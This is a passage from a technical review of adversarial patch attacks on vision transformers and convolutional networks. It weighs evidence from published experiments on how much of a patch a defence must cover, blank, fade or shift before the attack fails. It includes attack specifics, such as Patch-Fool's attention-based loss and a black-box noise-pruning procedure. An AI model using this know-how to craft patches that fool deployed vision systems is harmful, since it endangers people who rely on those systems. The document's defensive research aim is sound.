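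K is stated for the tests with several patches per image, so they could have settled how much of a patch must be altered. Under the name RP2, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used K = 4 against two 40-pixel patches and against three 35-pixel patches. Four tokens can cover at most 32% of the combined area of the two patches, where the reported ImageNet accuracy is 77.2%, and at most 28% of the three, where it is 76.8%. On their own, these results would be strong evidence that altering a third of the patch area is enough to make the attack fail.

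But all 24 accuracies in the rows for two, three and four RP2 patches, with and without the defence and on both datasets, are identical to those in the GDPA rows for 40, 45 and 50 pixels. Two different attacks would not produce identical results by chance, so the most likely explanation is a copying error, and there is no way to tell which attack the numbers belong to. Only the row for five 25-pixel patches is new. In that test, the defence raised ImageNet accuracy from 3.1% to 73.4% with K = 8, which covers at most 55% of the combined patch area. This is compatible with the half-patch claim, but it cannot show that altering less would be enough.

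The location of the surviving part matters too. If a defence disables eight of the nine squares under a 40-pixel patch aligned to the grid, the remnant may be a corner of 8 by 8 pixels. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that transformers appear to compensate for patches smaller than a token. However, an 8-pixel patch that Lovisotto and colleagues optimised to work alone still brought ViT-B down to about 50%. A leftover corner would probably do much less, because it was optimised only as part of a larger patch.

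### Studies that cover a growing share

No published study of ViT classifiers seems to plot attack success against the share of the patch altered. The closest studies used convolutional networks, and their results suggest that altering half the patch or less is enough to make the attack fail.

*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) tested universal, targeted patches covering 5–7% of the image. The defence finds the region with the most influence on the prediction, draws a box around it that covers about 20% of the image, and transplants the contents into other images. If those images then receive the same label, the defence treats the contents as adversarial and blanks a random selection of pixels in the box. The researchers varied the share of pixels blanked from 25% to 100%. As long as the box encloses the patch, the defence blanks roughly the same share of the patch.

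They report how often the defence both detected an attack and changed the model's label. Dividing this by the detection rate shows how often the attacker's label survived the blanking. The first two columns of figures below come from that calculation, and the others are Chen and colleagues' robust accuracies. All figures are percentages averaged over patch sizes.

| Dataset | Attacker's label survives, 25% blanked | Attacker's label survives, 50% blanked | Correct label, 25% blanked | Correct label, 50% blanked | Correct label, 100% blanked |
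|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16 | 0.1 | 58.2 | 69.3 | 75.2 |
| ImageNette (10 ImageNet categories) | 65 | 4 | 34.6 | 91.0 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 3 | 0.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
| Place365 (scenes) | 17 | 0.0 | 63.4 | 74.5 | 75.1 |

Blanking half of the pixels stopped the targeted attack almost completely on all four datasets. When a quarter were blanked, survival ranged from 3% on faces to 65% on ImageNette, possibly because ImageNette has only ten labels, so the target label has fewer others to outscore when the patch is weakened. ImageNette is also easy for the model to classify, but that doesn't seem to have helped the model resist the attack until more of the patch was blanked.

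With half the pixels blanked, about 27% of the ImageNet attacks no longer produced the target label, but the model's answer was still wrong. Some of those errors came from the missing image content, not the patch. Blanking alone never raised accuracy on faces above 48.1%, even when it covered the whole box, because the box can hide much of what identifies a person.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proposes a control for this problem in tests of models that locate people. The method first places a plain grey patch on each image and keeps only the images on which the model still finds the person. It then counts how many of those images the model fails on when the patch is adversarial. Chen and colleagues' full blanking is a rougher control, because it covers much more of the image than the patch did. Even so, on every dataset, accuracy with half the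 pixels blanked was within about six points of accuracy with all of them blanked, so removing the rest of the patch could add little.

What replaced the covered pixels made a large difference at low coverage. When Chen and colleagues filled them with a generative network instead of blanking them, the model still predicted the attacker's label at 25% coverage in 45% of detected ImageNet attacks and 81% of those on Place365. The network reconstructs missing pixels from the ones around them, and at 25% most of those still belonged to the patch. At 50% coverage, the rates fell to 3% and 1%. With the whole box replaced, filling gave better accuracy than blanking on every dataset, reaching 64.6% on faces.

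Random pixels are an unusual kind of damage, because they thin out the whole patch evenly. Hands, bags and lamp posts cover one continuous area. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, studied patches that hide people from object detectors such as YOLOv2, and measured the detector's average precision with 10%, 20% and 30% of the patch covered. Here a higher number means a weaker attack:

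| Patch | Intact | 10% covered | 20% covered | 30% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (no attack) | 96.2 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| AdvPatch | 18.6 | 51.5 | 60.2 | 74.7 |
| AdvTexture | 26.0 | 51.7 | 72.5 | 86.9 |
| T-SEA | 20.2 | 36.3 | 48.4 | 70.4 |
| DePatch | 17.8 | 22.4 | 27.7 | 45.9 |

With the noise patch as the baseline, AdvPatch lost 42% of its effect when 10% of the patch was covered and 73% when 30% was covered. AdvTexture lost 88% at 30% coverage. Both attacks fail at much lower coverage than the half-patch rule suggests.

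Cheng and colleagues attribute the weakness of partly covered patches to "self-coupling", in which each part of the patch comes to depend on the others because the attacker optimises them all at once. Their claim that the attack succeeds only if the patch is intact is too strong, because AdvPatch still reduced the detector's precision to 51.5 with a tenth of the patch covered, compared with 96.4 for noise. They optimised their own patch, DePatch, with random blocks missing, and it kept 63% of its effect with 30% of it covered. How much of a patch must be altered before the attack fails therefore depends on how the attacker trained it, and a threshold measured on ordinary patches applies only to them.

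Neither set of results carries over directly to ViTs, because a convolutional network has no token grid and a detector that misses a person makes a different kind of error from a classifier that calls a banana a toaster. If the toy calculation in the previous section is roughly right, random pixel damage should weaken a ViT patch that works by capturing attention more than one continuous cover would. Applying both kinds of damage to such a patch on the same ViT would test this.

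### Altering the whole patch a little

STRAP-ViT changes a few tokens heavily, whereas *ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023) changes all or nearly all of the patch but keeps most of its content.

ODDR slides a window of 20 by 20 pixels across the image in steps of 10 and looks for fragments that stand out. It does this with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and treats items that are quickly separated from the rest as outliers. Where outliers cluster, it places a square mask and simplifies the pixels inside by singular value decomposition:

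$$M=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

M holds the pixel values in one colour channel, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern in M. ODDR keeps the strongest patterns until they account for 70–85% of the total and drops the rest, which tends to remove fine detail.

On ViT-B/16, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 36.7% to 83.1% against Adversarial Patch, from 9.2% to 82.9% against LaVAN, and from 68.4% to 82.6% against GDPA, compared with 85.8% on clean images. Swin gave similar results, with 81.2–81.9% after the defence. A patch can therefore fail even when most of its content, by this measure, remains. The undefended accuracies are far higher than in the STRAP-ViT tests of attacks with the same names (for Adversarial Patch, 36.7% compared with 3.6% or less), so these patches may have been weaker and easier to defeat.

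ODDR's isolation forest improved the overlap between the detected region and the true patch by up to 20% over DBSCAN, a standard clustering method. The researchers didn't report how accuracy changed with overlap, so this comparison doesn't show how much overlap is enough to stop the attack. Simplifying the masked region gave accuracy up to 15% higher than overwriting it with its lowest, highest or average pixel value. Overwriting removes more of the attack, so its lower accuracy must come from also removing useful image information. The researchers say that averaging works well when the mask fits the patch closely, but loses useful information when the mask extends past the patch.

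Defences with a formal guarantee avoid partial coverage by using masks large enough to hide the whole patch. *PatchCleanser* (2021) warns that underestimating the patch's size or shape makes these defences less robust.

A defender might also mask the image without first locating the patch. In *Image integrity analysis under defense approaches against adversarial patches*, Siritanawan, Chunhachatchawhankhun and Kotani (2025) applied fixed masking patterns across the whole image, so that some of the mask would cover part of the patch wherever it was. They report that this reduced attack success while keeping classification accuracy reasonable, which is evidence that covering part of a patch can weaken it even when the defender doesn't know which parts matter.

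For a ViT, the pattern of alteration should matter. Suppose a defender deletes half of all tokens at random, including half of the patch's. In the toy calculation, the patch's share of attention doesn't change, because the patch and the rest of the image lose the same proportion of tokens. Blanking those squares instead lowers the share, because their tokens stay in the input and still receive attention. Stripes narrower than a token would have a larger effect, because they would damage every token the patch occupies.

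### The same share can matter a lot or not at all

*Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on ViTs that removes noise from an image while keeping it misclassified. The attacker can see only the model's final label. The attack starts with an image that has enough random noise for the model to misclassify it. It divides the image into blocks, removes the noise from the noisiest block, and queries the model again. If the label is no longer wrong, it restores the noise in that block before moving to the next. After trying every block, it halves the block size and repeats the process.

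Most of the noise is unnecessary. On one small ViT with 16-pixel squares, the procedure reduced the median size of the noise from 40.5 to 4.3, where size is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. The method deletes some blocks and leaves the others unchanged, so squaring the ratio of these sizes gives an estimate of the area that still has noise. If the original noise was about equally strong everywhere, that area was about 1% of the image. For the other four transformer and hybrid models in the same test, the estimate is between 2% and 5%.

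The noise in this attack begins as a random pattern over the whole image, not a patch, and nobody has optimised its parts to work together, so it may be much more redundant than a patch. The order of deletion also favours the attacker, because it keeps the blocks that the error depends on, which a defender would want to delete first.

For each of the 196 squares into which a tiny ViT divides an image, Shi and colleagues found the smallest fraction of the noise that had to remain for the image to stay misclassified. This fraction varied greatly across the image. In many squares it was zero, meaning that all of the noise there could be removed without ending the attack. A value near one would mean that even a slight reduction corrects the label. Altering 5% of such an image could therefore end the attack or have no effect, depending on the squares chosen. The DETR experiment by Lovisotto and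 colleagues, in which replacing one token undid most of the damage, is an example of this dependence with a real patch.

### What the defender gives up

A defender who can't tell which part of the patch matters can cover more. How much accuracy this loses depends on how well the model handles missing content, and ViTs handle it well. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) blacked out randomly chosen 16-pixel squares of clean ImageNet images. With half of the squares gone, DeiT-S classified 70% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% for the convolutional ResNet50. The best DeiT accuracy was about 60% with 80% of the image missing, and DeiT-B reached 37% with 90% missing.

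The class token explains part of this. Naseer and colleagues compared its final value for the complete image with its value for the damaged one. In DeiT-B, the correlation was 0.90 with a quarter of the squares missing, 0.77 with half missing and 0.56 with three quarters missing. For the equivalent features in ResNet50, it was only 0.32 with a quarter missing. In DeiT-B's attention maps, the early layers attend to the whole image and the deeper ones concentrate on the squares that are still visible.

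STRAP-ViT alters at most eight tokens, which is very few compared with those losses. A badly aligned 50-pixel patch can touch as many as 25 squares of the grid, but that is still only 13% of the image. A ViT should usually still recognise the object after losing all 25, provided that the object isn't underneath them. On this evidence, a defender who knows where the patch is has little reason to alter only half of it.

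Images with no patch are the harder problem, because altering too many of their tokens reduces accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues keep K low for this reason, but even their small K lowered ViT-B/16's clean accuracy by 0.4 points on ImageNet and 1.8 on Caltech-101. A loss of 1.8 points is large for a change to at most about 4% of the tokens, given that DeiT-S kept 70% accuracy with half of its squares blacked out, though the comparison is loose because the models and datasets differ. The loss may be this large because STRAP-ViT picks the tokens that look least like an average image, and in a clean photograph those may well belong to the object, whereas Naseer and colleagues chose their squares at random.

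## Do larger patches and stronger attacks survive more damage?

Erasing half of a 50-by-50-pixel patch leaves 1,250 of the attacker's pixels, almost five times as many as in an intact patch that fills a single square. One would therefore expect large patches to survive damage better than small ones, and strong attacks better than weak ones. Researchers have measured in detail how size and strength affect intact patches. But almost nobody has compared patches of different sizes or strengths after damaging them to the same degree, so much of the answer has to be inferred from the most that the remaining part of a patch could do.

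### Attacking more tokens

Gu and colleagues attacked one, two, three or four of the 196 tokens (squares) in each image. They trained DeiT-small and ResNet50 with identical settings because they had found that normalisation techniques alone could change a network's vulnerability considerably. The two models had similar accuracy on clean images (79.9% and 78.8%). In each test, the researchers filled the chosen squares with random noise, then adjusted it over 10,000 steps to make the correct label less probable. The table gives fooling rates in percent, each averaged over about 19,600 images.

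| Tokens attacked | Share of the image | DeiT-small | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 61.5 | 30.6 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 95.4 | 59.3 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 99.9 | 77.1 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 100 | 87.2 |

These figures, like those for Patch-Fool below, come from 2021 and 2022 studies of the first generation of ViTs. The exact percentages are a poor guide to newer models, but the pattern is more likely to hold.

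Attacks using two tokens succeed on 95.4% of images, compared with 61.5% for one token. Two independent tries, each with a 61.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once on only 85% of images, and on fewer in practice because some images are harder to attack than others. The two tokens therefore seem to have a combined effect that neither has alone. This helps the attacker while the patch is intact, but it also means that losing one token could weaken the attack by more than that token's own contribution.

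The same table gives an upper limit on how well a damaged patch can work. If a defender restores one of two attacked tokens to its original pixels, a one-token attack remains, so the fooling rate on DeiT-small should drop from 95.4% to at most about 61.5%. If the defender restores two of four tokens, the fooling rate could still be as high as 95.4%. Restoring half of the attacked tokens therefore guarantees a sizeable improvement against the two-token attack but almost none against the four-token attack.

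### Why a small patch is not a piece of a large one

Dutta and Zhang more recently extended the comparison to larger areas with IAP, their nearly invisible patch. They attacked the base-size Swin Transformer and counted an attack as successful only if the model classified the image as "toaster". The success rate was 72.2% when the patch covered 2% of the image, at least 90.7% when it covered 4% or more, and 99.4% at 14%, the size of their standard 84-pixel patch.

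The attacker optimised a new patch at each size, so these figures don't measure how well a damaged patch survives. Restoring 71% of the 84-pixel patch would leave an area equal to 4% of the image, and patches optimised at that size succeeded at least 90.7% of the time. But those patches each contained a whole attack, while the remnant would contain only whatever part of the larger attack happened to lie there. The figures show that a large patch has room for several complete attacks, any one of which could succeed if the others were lost, but they don't show that the attacker's large patches contained more than one.

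IAP probably doesn't use the extra room in a larger patch for spare copies of the attack. Its optimisation stops as soon as the model's confidence in the target label reaches 0.9, or after 1,000 steps, and the average confidence of its successful attacks on ImageNet was 0.84. A larger patch therefore doesn't push the prediction much further than a smaller one. Dutta and Zhang report that larger patches are harder to see, because the attack can spread the changes over a wider area. This helps IAP get past defences that search for conspicuous regions. A large IAP patch could even be more fragile than an equally successful small one, if the attack depends on every part of the patch.

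A patch might survive more damage if the attacker keeps optimising it after the label changes. Gu and colleagues found that, on images where the attack worked, it needed an average of only 294 steps to fool DeiT-small and 455 to fool ResNet50. In a 10,000-step run, nearly all of the remaining steps go into making the correct label even less probable. Nobody seems to have tested whether these extra steps make the patch more durable.

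### How Patch-Fool works

Patch-Fool provides the most detailed evidence on attack strength because it tests versions of the attack that limit how many pixels the attacker may change and by how much.

The attack begins by choosing a token. For every token j, Fu and colleagues add up the attention it receives in the fifth layer from all queries i in all heads h:

$$s_j=\sum_{h,i}a_j^{(5,h,i)}$$

The method targets the token with the highest total. If the attacker may use several tokens, it also takes the next highest, so the attacked squares don't have to be next to each other. The fifth layer is early enough that each token still roughly corresponds to its own square. In later layers, the tokens have mixed in so much information from one another that their attention is a less reliable guide to which part of the picture to attack.

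The attack then changes the pixels of the chosen square p to increase a combined loss:

$$J=J_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\sum_{l}\sum_{h,i}a_p^{(l,h,i)}$$

J_CE is the ordinary classification loss, and the second term, weighted by α = 0.002, is the attention paid to the attacked token in every layer l. The two goals can conflict because the change that attracts the most attention may also make the correct label more probable. When this happens in a layer, the method removes the conflicting part of that layer's attention gradient before updating the pixels.

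Fu and colleagues ran the attack for 250 steps on 2,500 ImageNet photographs, using the Adam optimiser with a step size that started at 0.2 and shrank by 5% every ten steps. DeiT-B's robust accuracy dropped to 19.0% when the attack used one token, 1.0% with two, and below 0.1% with three or four.

The attention term helps Patch-Fool only if its conflicts with the label loss are removed. When the researchers simply added the two losses together, DeiT-B kept 63.5% robust accuracy against the one-token attack, compared with 22.1% when they left out the attention term. Even with conflicts removed, including the attention term improved the attack by only about three points over leaving it out. As with Attention-Fool on the same model, most of Patch-Fool's strength comes from ordinary optimisation of the label.

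### Changing fewer pixels

Sparse Patch-Fool limits the number of changed pixels by scoring every pixel in the permitted squares and changing only the k with the highest scores. It updates both the scores and the pixel values as it runs.

Fu and colleagues state k as a percentage of the whole image. The table converts it to a share of the attacked squares and gives robust accuracy in percent. One square is 0.51% of a 224-pixel image, so changing 0.1% of the image inside one square means changing about 20% of that square. Without an attack, DeiT-S (the official version of DeiT-small) classified 79.5% of images correctly and DeiT-B 81.9%. Dashes mark untested combinations. The bottom row comes from the unrestricted attack without the attention term.

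| Share of pixels changed | DeiT-S, 1 token | DeiT-S, 2 tokens | DeiT-S, 4 tokens | DeiT-B, 1 token | DeiT-B, 2 tokens | DeiT-B, 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | – | 67.2 | 52.2 | – | 71.4 | 58.9 |
| 10% | 69.0 | 56.5 | – | 73.0 | 61.5 | – |
| 20% | 59.7 | – | 7.6 | 65.3 | – | 12.1 |
| 29% | – | 21.5 | 1.7 | – | 32.2 | 4.1 |
| 39% | – | 11.7 | 0.3 | – | 22.9 | 1.0 |
| 59% | 26.8 | 3.2 | – | 41.2 | 10.4 | – |
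| 78% | 16.6 | 0.9 | – | 32.1 | 4.4 | – |
| 100% | 6.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Each entry is roughly the lowest accuracy a defender would get by restoring the remaining pixels, as with the smaller patches in Attention-Fool's tests. Restoring 80% of a one-token patch leaves 20% of its pixels changed, so DeiT-S should classify at least about 60% of images correctly. If the defender restores only 41%, accuracy should be at least about 27%.

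Worst-case accuracy falls quickly as the patch grows. When a fifth of the patch's pixels survive, the worst case for DeiT-S is 59.7% if the patch covers one token and 7.6% if it covers four. The number of surviving pixels explains most of this difference. A fifth of a four-token patch is about 200 pixels, the same as 78% of a one-token patch. With that many pixels, the attack reduces DeiT-S's accuracy to 16.6% when the patch covers one token, 11.7% when it covers two and 7.6% when it covers four. It is therefore hard to judge the worst case from the fraction of the patch that was altered without also knowing the patch's size.

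The true worst-case accuracies are somewhat lower than those in the table, because the search evidently missed stronger attacks. An attacker who can place the same number of pixels anywhere in the image can always do at least as well as one confined to a few squares. Yet when the attack changed 0.05% of the image, ResNet-50's robust accuracy was 38.5% with the pixels confined to 32 squares and 49.2% with no restriction. For DeiT-S, the corresponding figures were 65.1% with eight squares and 68.4% with no restriction.

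A comparison with Attention-Fool supports the same conclusion. Lovisotto and colleagues reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 39.2% with a solid square covering 56% of one token, while Sparse Patch-Fool needed 59% of a token's pixels to reduce it to 41.2%. Sparse Patch-Fool did no better even though it could select both the token and the pixels.

### Changing each pixel less

Mild Patch-Fool lets the attacker change every pixel in the chosen squares but limits the size of each change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by up to about 3% of the full range. The table again gives robust accuracy in percent.

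| Largest change to a pixel | DeiT-S, 1 token | DeiT-S, 4 tokens | ResNet-50, 1 token | ResNet-50, 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 (3% of the range) | 66.8 | 28.3 | 51.2 | 15.0 |
| 16/255 (6%) | 60.6 | 7.3 | 43.7 | 5.9 |
| 32/255 (13%) | 45.8 | 0.6 | 35.2 | 2.4 |
| 128/255 (50%) | 14.5 | 0.0 | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| No limit | 6.3 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 1.0 |

The table omits the two-token results because some are doubtful. Fu and colleagues report identical figures for DeiT-S and the smaller DeiT-Ti at the two lowest limits (54.65% and 34.62%), which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

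These limits correspond to a defender who fades the patch, moving every pixel part of the way back to its original value. If the defender moves each pixel halfway back, no pixel can differ from the original by more than half the range. In the one-token DeiT-S column, 45.8% is therefore the worst case for a patch faded by seven eighths, and 14.5% is the worst case for one faded by half. For a four-token patch, even fading by seven eighths guarantees almost nothing. In practice, a defender rarely knows the original pixels and can only estimate them from the surroundings.

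Fading a patch by half seems to offer less protection than restoring about half of its pixels. The one-token attack reduced DeiT-S to 14.5% accuracy when it could change every pixel by half the range, and to 26.8% when it could change 59% of the pixels by any amount. Both figures are worst cases, and nobody has applied the two treatments to the same finished patch.

Fu and colleagues also limited the total size of the changes, measured as the square root of the summed squares over all attacked tokens. With this total capped at 4, DeiT-S classified 22.8% of images correctly when the attack used one token and only 0.3% when it used four. The same amount of change was much more effective when spread over a larger area. A large patch can therefore hold more total change than a small one, and it also needs less.

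Gu and colleagues found the same trade-off between size and strength when they tested barely visible patches. With changes limited to about 8/255, the fooling rate on DeiT-small was 4.1% for a 16-pixel patch, 38.7% for a 32-pixel patch and 100% for a 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image. In principle, a defender could fade a patch of that largest size by 97% and it could still fool the model every time. However, the rates for small patches depend heavily on the setup. At the same limit, Mild Patch-Fool changed a single 16-pixel token and made DeiT-small wrong on about 16% of the images it had classified correctly. That is four times the rate Gu and colleagues measured for a patch of that size, perhaps because Patch-Fool chooses which token to attack, while they averaged over many positions.

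DeiT-S was much more sensitive than ResNet-50 to the density and strength of the attack in both variants. At full strength, a one-token attack did more damage to DeiT-S. With only 10% of the pixels changed, it did more damage to ResNet-50, leaving robust accuracy at 57.0%, compared with 69.0% for DeiT-S. ResNet-50 also suffered more at 8/255. With four tokens, DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet-50 only at the weakest settings. If damaged patches behave like weakened ones, small patches should lose their effect faster on a ViT than on a convolutional network. The convolutional network results in the previous section would then overstate how well small patches survive on ViTs.

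An attack's strength also depends on the target model. Fu and colleagues trained DeiT-Ti on images with small adversarial changes over their whole area, which raised its robust accuracy against a one-token patch from 4.0% to 22.5% but lowered its clean accuracy from 72.0% to 66.4%. Against four tokens, robust accuracy was still only 0.7%. A patch that barely succeeds against the adversarially trained model would presumably fail after less damage, but the researchers did not test this by damaging patches.

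### One large patch or several small ones

An attacker can also divide a fixed patch area among several patches. Khanal and colleagues compared this with using a single patch in late 2025, placing one to four LaVAN patches in the corners of ImageNet photographs. All four models they tested classify an image by a vote over partial views of it. Smoothed-ViT is a ViT that classifies this way, ECViT is a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, and Filtered-ViT is Smoothed-ViT with the researchers' own median filter in front. The table gives what they call robust accuracy, in percent.

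| Patches | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed-ViT | ECViT | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 53.2 | 43.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| Two of 1% | 51.9 | 42.5 | 35.1 | 29.7 |
| One of 2% | 46.7 | 40.1 | 32.5 | 28.6 |
| Three of 1% | 48.4 | 39.9 | 29.8 | 23.5 |
| One of 3% | 40.2 | 38.4 | 27.0 | 21.1 |
| Four of 1% | 46.3 | 31.2 | 23.2 | 18.3 |
| One of 4% | 36.7 | 35.3 | 24.7 | 20.1 |

All four models did better against two or three patches than against a single patch of the same total area. Against four patches, Filtered-ViT still did better than against the single patch, but the other three models did slightly worse.

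Part of the apparent harm from large patches may come from the metric. A result counts in the model's favour only if the correct label wins the vote by a required margin, which grows with patch size because a larger patch touches more of the partial views. If the views are vertical bands, going from a 1% patch to a 4% patch (from about 22 to 45 pixels wide) raises the required margin by about 20 percentage points, regardless of the patch's effect on the model. Khanal and colleagues' printed formula has no term for the number of patches, so the test may have been easier to pass with four small ones.

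Their clean accuracies are also puzzling. They define clean accuracy as accuracy on undisturbed images, which patch size cannot affect, but for Filtered-ViT it falls from 85.1% to 67.5% as the single patch grows from 1% to 4%. Either these figures come from attacked images or the defence was set up differently for each patch size.

The experiment may still contain some evidence about removal. The researchers describe their placement step as a function that takes one trained patch and a number of corners, which suggests that they pasted copies of the same patch. If so, the rows for four, three, two and one patches show what happens as a defender removes whole patches from a set of four. For Smoothed-ViT, removing the first patch raises robust accuracy by 8.7 points, while removing the next two adds only 3.9 points in total. For Filtered-ViT, the first removal adds 2.1 points and the next two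 add 4.8 in total. The first removal helps most only for some models, and even for those, the remaining copies still do damage because each one is a complete attack. A single large patch might have similar redundancy, but its training usually doesn't encourage it.

Several small patches are also harder to cover with a fixed number of tokens than one large patch. A single 45-pixel patch in a corner of a 224-pixel image overlaps nine tokens, eight of which contain 92% of its area. Four 22-pixel patches in the corners have about the same total area but overlap sixteen tokens, and the eight with the largest overlap contain only 73% of that area. A defence that changes eight tokens could therefore disable almost all of the single patch but would leave about a quarter of the four smaller patches in place.

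### Where the patch sits

The experiments above optimise a new patch for each size. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) came closer to altering a finished patch by shrinking ten ready-made universal patches from 50 by 50 pixels to 25 and 10 pixels without optimising them again. They pasted the patches at closely spaced positions across ImageNet photographs and recorded how ResNet-50 classified the results. An attack counted as successful if it changed a correct label to any incorrect one.

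In a separate comparison of several networks, they placed three of these patches at random positions. Shrinking the patches from 50 to 25 pixels reduced their success rates on ResNet-50 from 39% to 19%, from 32% to 19% and from 33% to 18%. On MobileNet-V2, a smaller convolutional network, the rates fell from 47–48% to 33–35%. The patches thus kept roughly half to three quarters of their effect at a quarter of the area. But shrinking keeps the whole pattern at a lower resolution, whereas covering part of a patch removes some of the pattern and leaves the rest at full size. These universal patches also had to work at different scales, which may have made them more robust to shrinking.

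Position mattered a great deal for these networks. When the attacker could choose the best position for each image, the 50-pixel patches that Kimhi and colleagues report on succeeded on 84% and 94% of images. Even 10-pixel patches, which cover 0.2% of the image, succeeded on 69% and 71%. With thousands of positions to try, a plain grey square might also change the label at one of them, especially in images that the model only just classifies correctly. The researchers did not report a control test for this.

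The benchmark is also smaller than its description suggests. Fifty thousand images, ten patches, three sizes and 12,544 positions make nearly 19 billion combinations, but Kimhi and colleagues ran the model only about 110 million times. They say they skipped positions where the patch would extend beyond the frame, but that cannot account for a gap this large. That many runs would be enough to map about 290 images completely, with every patch and size.

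They then used a segmentation model, which outlines objects, to place the patch where it would cover as much of the object as possible. For one of the 50-pixel patches, this raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 39% at random positions to 46%. Some of the increase must come from hiding the object, and blanking the patch would not undo that effect.

Kimhi and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and ViTs seem much less sensitive to the patch's position. Gu and colleagues found that the fooling rate on DeiT-tiny was similar wherever they put the patch, even for images with the object in the centre. On ResNet18, attacks near the centre worked best, even when the object was in a corner. Patch-Fool's results are consistent with this. Choosing the token at random instead of by its attention raised DeiT-B's robust accuracy only from 22.1% to 24.8%. For ResNet-152, choosing a random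 square instead of the most sensitive one raised it from 22.6% to 32.1%.

If a ViT is about equally vulnerable everywhere in the image, the location of the surviving part of a patch matters little. The content of that part and how well it fills the squares of the grid should matter more.

### Does strength before damage predict survival after it?

The available measurements of damaged patches suggest that an attack's strength when intact is a poor predictor of how well it survives damage. Cheng and colleagues tested partly covered patches on object detectors. AdvPatch and DePatch were almost equally strong when intact, but DePatch kept far more of its effect when partly covered. T-SEA was slightly weaker than AdvPatch when intact but more harmful with 10% covered.

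In the DETR experiment, the stronger patch was more fragile because it relied on a single token. A strong attack must spread attention over many tokens to gain the extra durability that the toy calculation predicts.

The evidence on size is weaker, because most tests change the size of the patch without controlling the share that the defender alters. For example, STRAP-ViT had similar results against 40-, 45- and 50-pixel patches, but the number of tokens it changed is unknown, so the share of each patch it altered is also unknown.

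What remains of a damaged patch can be much less effective than an intact patch of the same size. Chen and colleagues tested convolutional networks with patches covering 5–7% of the image and blanked half of each patch's pixels. The remaining area was larger than the four squares with which Gu and colleagues fooled ResNet50 87% of the time, but on ImageNet the model's error rate was only about six percentage points higher than when the whole patch was blank. Chen and colleagues used universal patches aimed at one label, which are weaker than attacks optimised for a single image, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

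Researchers have found that larger, denser and stronger patches do more harm to ViTs when the attacker optimises them at that size, density or strength. This suggests that a remnant of a large patch could do more harm than the same fraction of a small one. It is unknown whether it usually does, and the blanking test gives reason to doubt it for ordinary patches. It is not safe to infer that stronger attacks survive more damage, because the detector results include clear exceptions.

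## What happens when the patch is shifted, recoloured or blurred instead of covered?

Unlike a cover, a shift can change every token that a patch occupies. Suppose a patch of 112 by 112 pixels exactly fills 49 squares of the grid, then moves one pixel to the right. In each square, the last column of pixels moves into the next square, the other 15 columns move one place to the right, and a new column enters from the left. All 49 tokens change, and in the toy calculation this kind of spread-out damage hurts an attention-capturing patch most.

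How much a shift or blur changes a patch depends on how fine its pattern is. If the brightness rises and falls smoothly across the patch, repeating every 16 pixels, the pattern still has a correlation of 0.92 with the original after a one-pixel shift. If it repeats every 4 pixels, the correlation is zero, and if it repeats every 2 pixels, the shift turns the pattern into its own negative. Blur also affects fine patterns more. Averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbours leaves 95% of the contrast in the 16-pixel pattern but only a third in the 4-pixel one. Both treatments should therefore weaken patches made of fine noise but not those made of broad shapes.

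### Moving a finished patch

Gu and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that alter a finished patch on a ViT. They optimised patches for one image at one position, then moved them without optimising again. A 16-pixel patch transferred much better when they moved it by whole tokens, so that it landed exactly on another token's square, than when they moved it by one pixel. The supplement to the conference version, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, gives fooling rates for a 112-pixel patch moved by 4, 16 and 64 pixels. Ranges in the table cover moves along either axis or, in the last row, patches from the three other models.

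| Change to the 112-pixel patch | DeiT-small | DeiT-tiny | ResNet50 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved 4 pixels along one axis | 5.25–5.75 | 12.5–12.75 | 6.25–6.5 | 9.75–11.25 |
| Moved 16 pixels along one axis | 34.5–35 | 54 | 5.75–7.25 | 10.25–11.5 |
| Moved 64 pixels along one axis | 18.25–22 | 30.75–31 | 5.5–6 | 9.25–9.5 |
| Moved 4 pixels along both axes | 4.75 | 13.5 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Moved 16 pixels along both axes | 18.5 | 33 | 4.5 | 9 |
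| Moved 64 pixels along both axes | 9.75 | 17.5 | 6 | 8.25 |
| Left in place, but made for another model | 5–5.25 | 11.75–12.25 | 5.5–5.75 | 8–9.25 |

A patch of this size fools any of these models almost every time if it stays in its original place, since even a barely visible version fooled them on at least 98% of images.

The rates in the last row hardly depend on which model the patch came from, so they probably show how often any noisy square covering a quarter of the image causes an error. On both DeiTs, a patch moved by 4 pixels does no better than this baseline. The shift has removed essentially everything the attacker gained from the optimisation, although every pixel of the patch is still in the image.

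The ResNets are no more tolerant. On them, every shifted patch falls to about the baseline, whether or not the shift matches the ViTs' token grid. These figures suggest that any patch optimised for one exact spot is fragile, although Shao and others describe sensitivity to position as a special weakness of patches on ViTs. The grid adds other positions where the patch still partly works. Gu and colleagues call a patch moved by whole tokens "still highly effective", which is generous given the drop from nearly 100% to 35% on DeiT-small.

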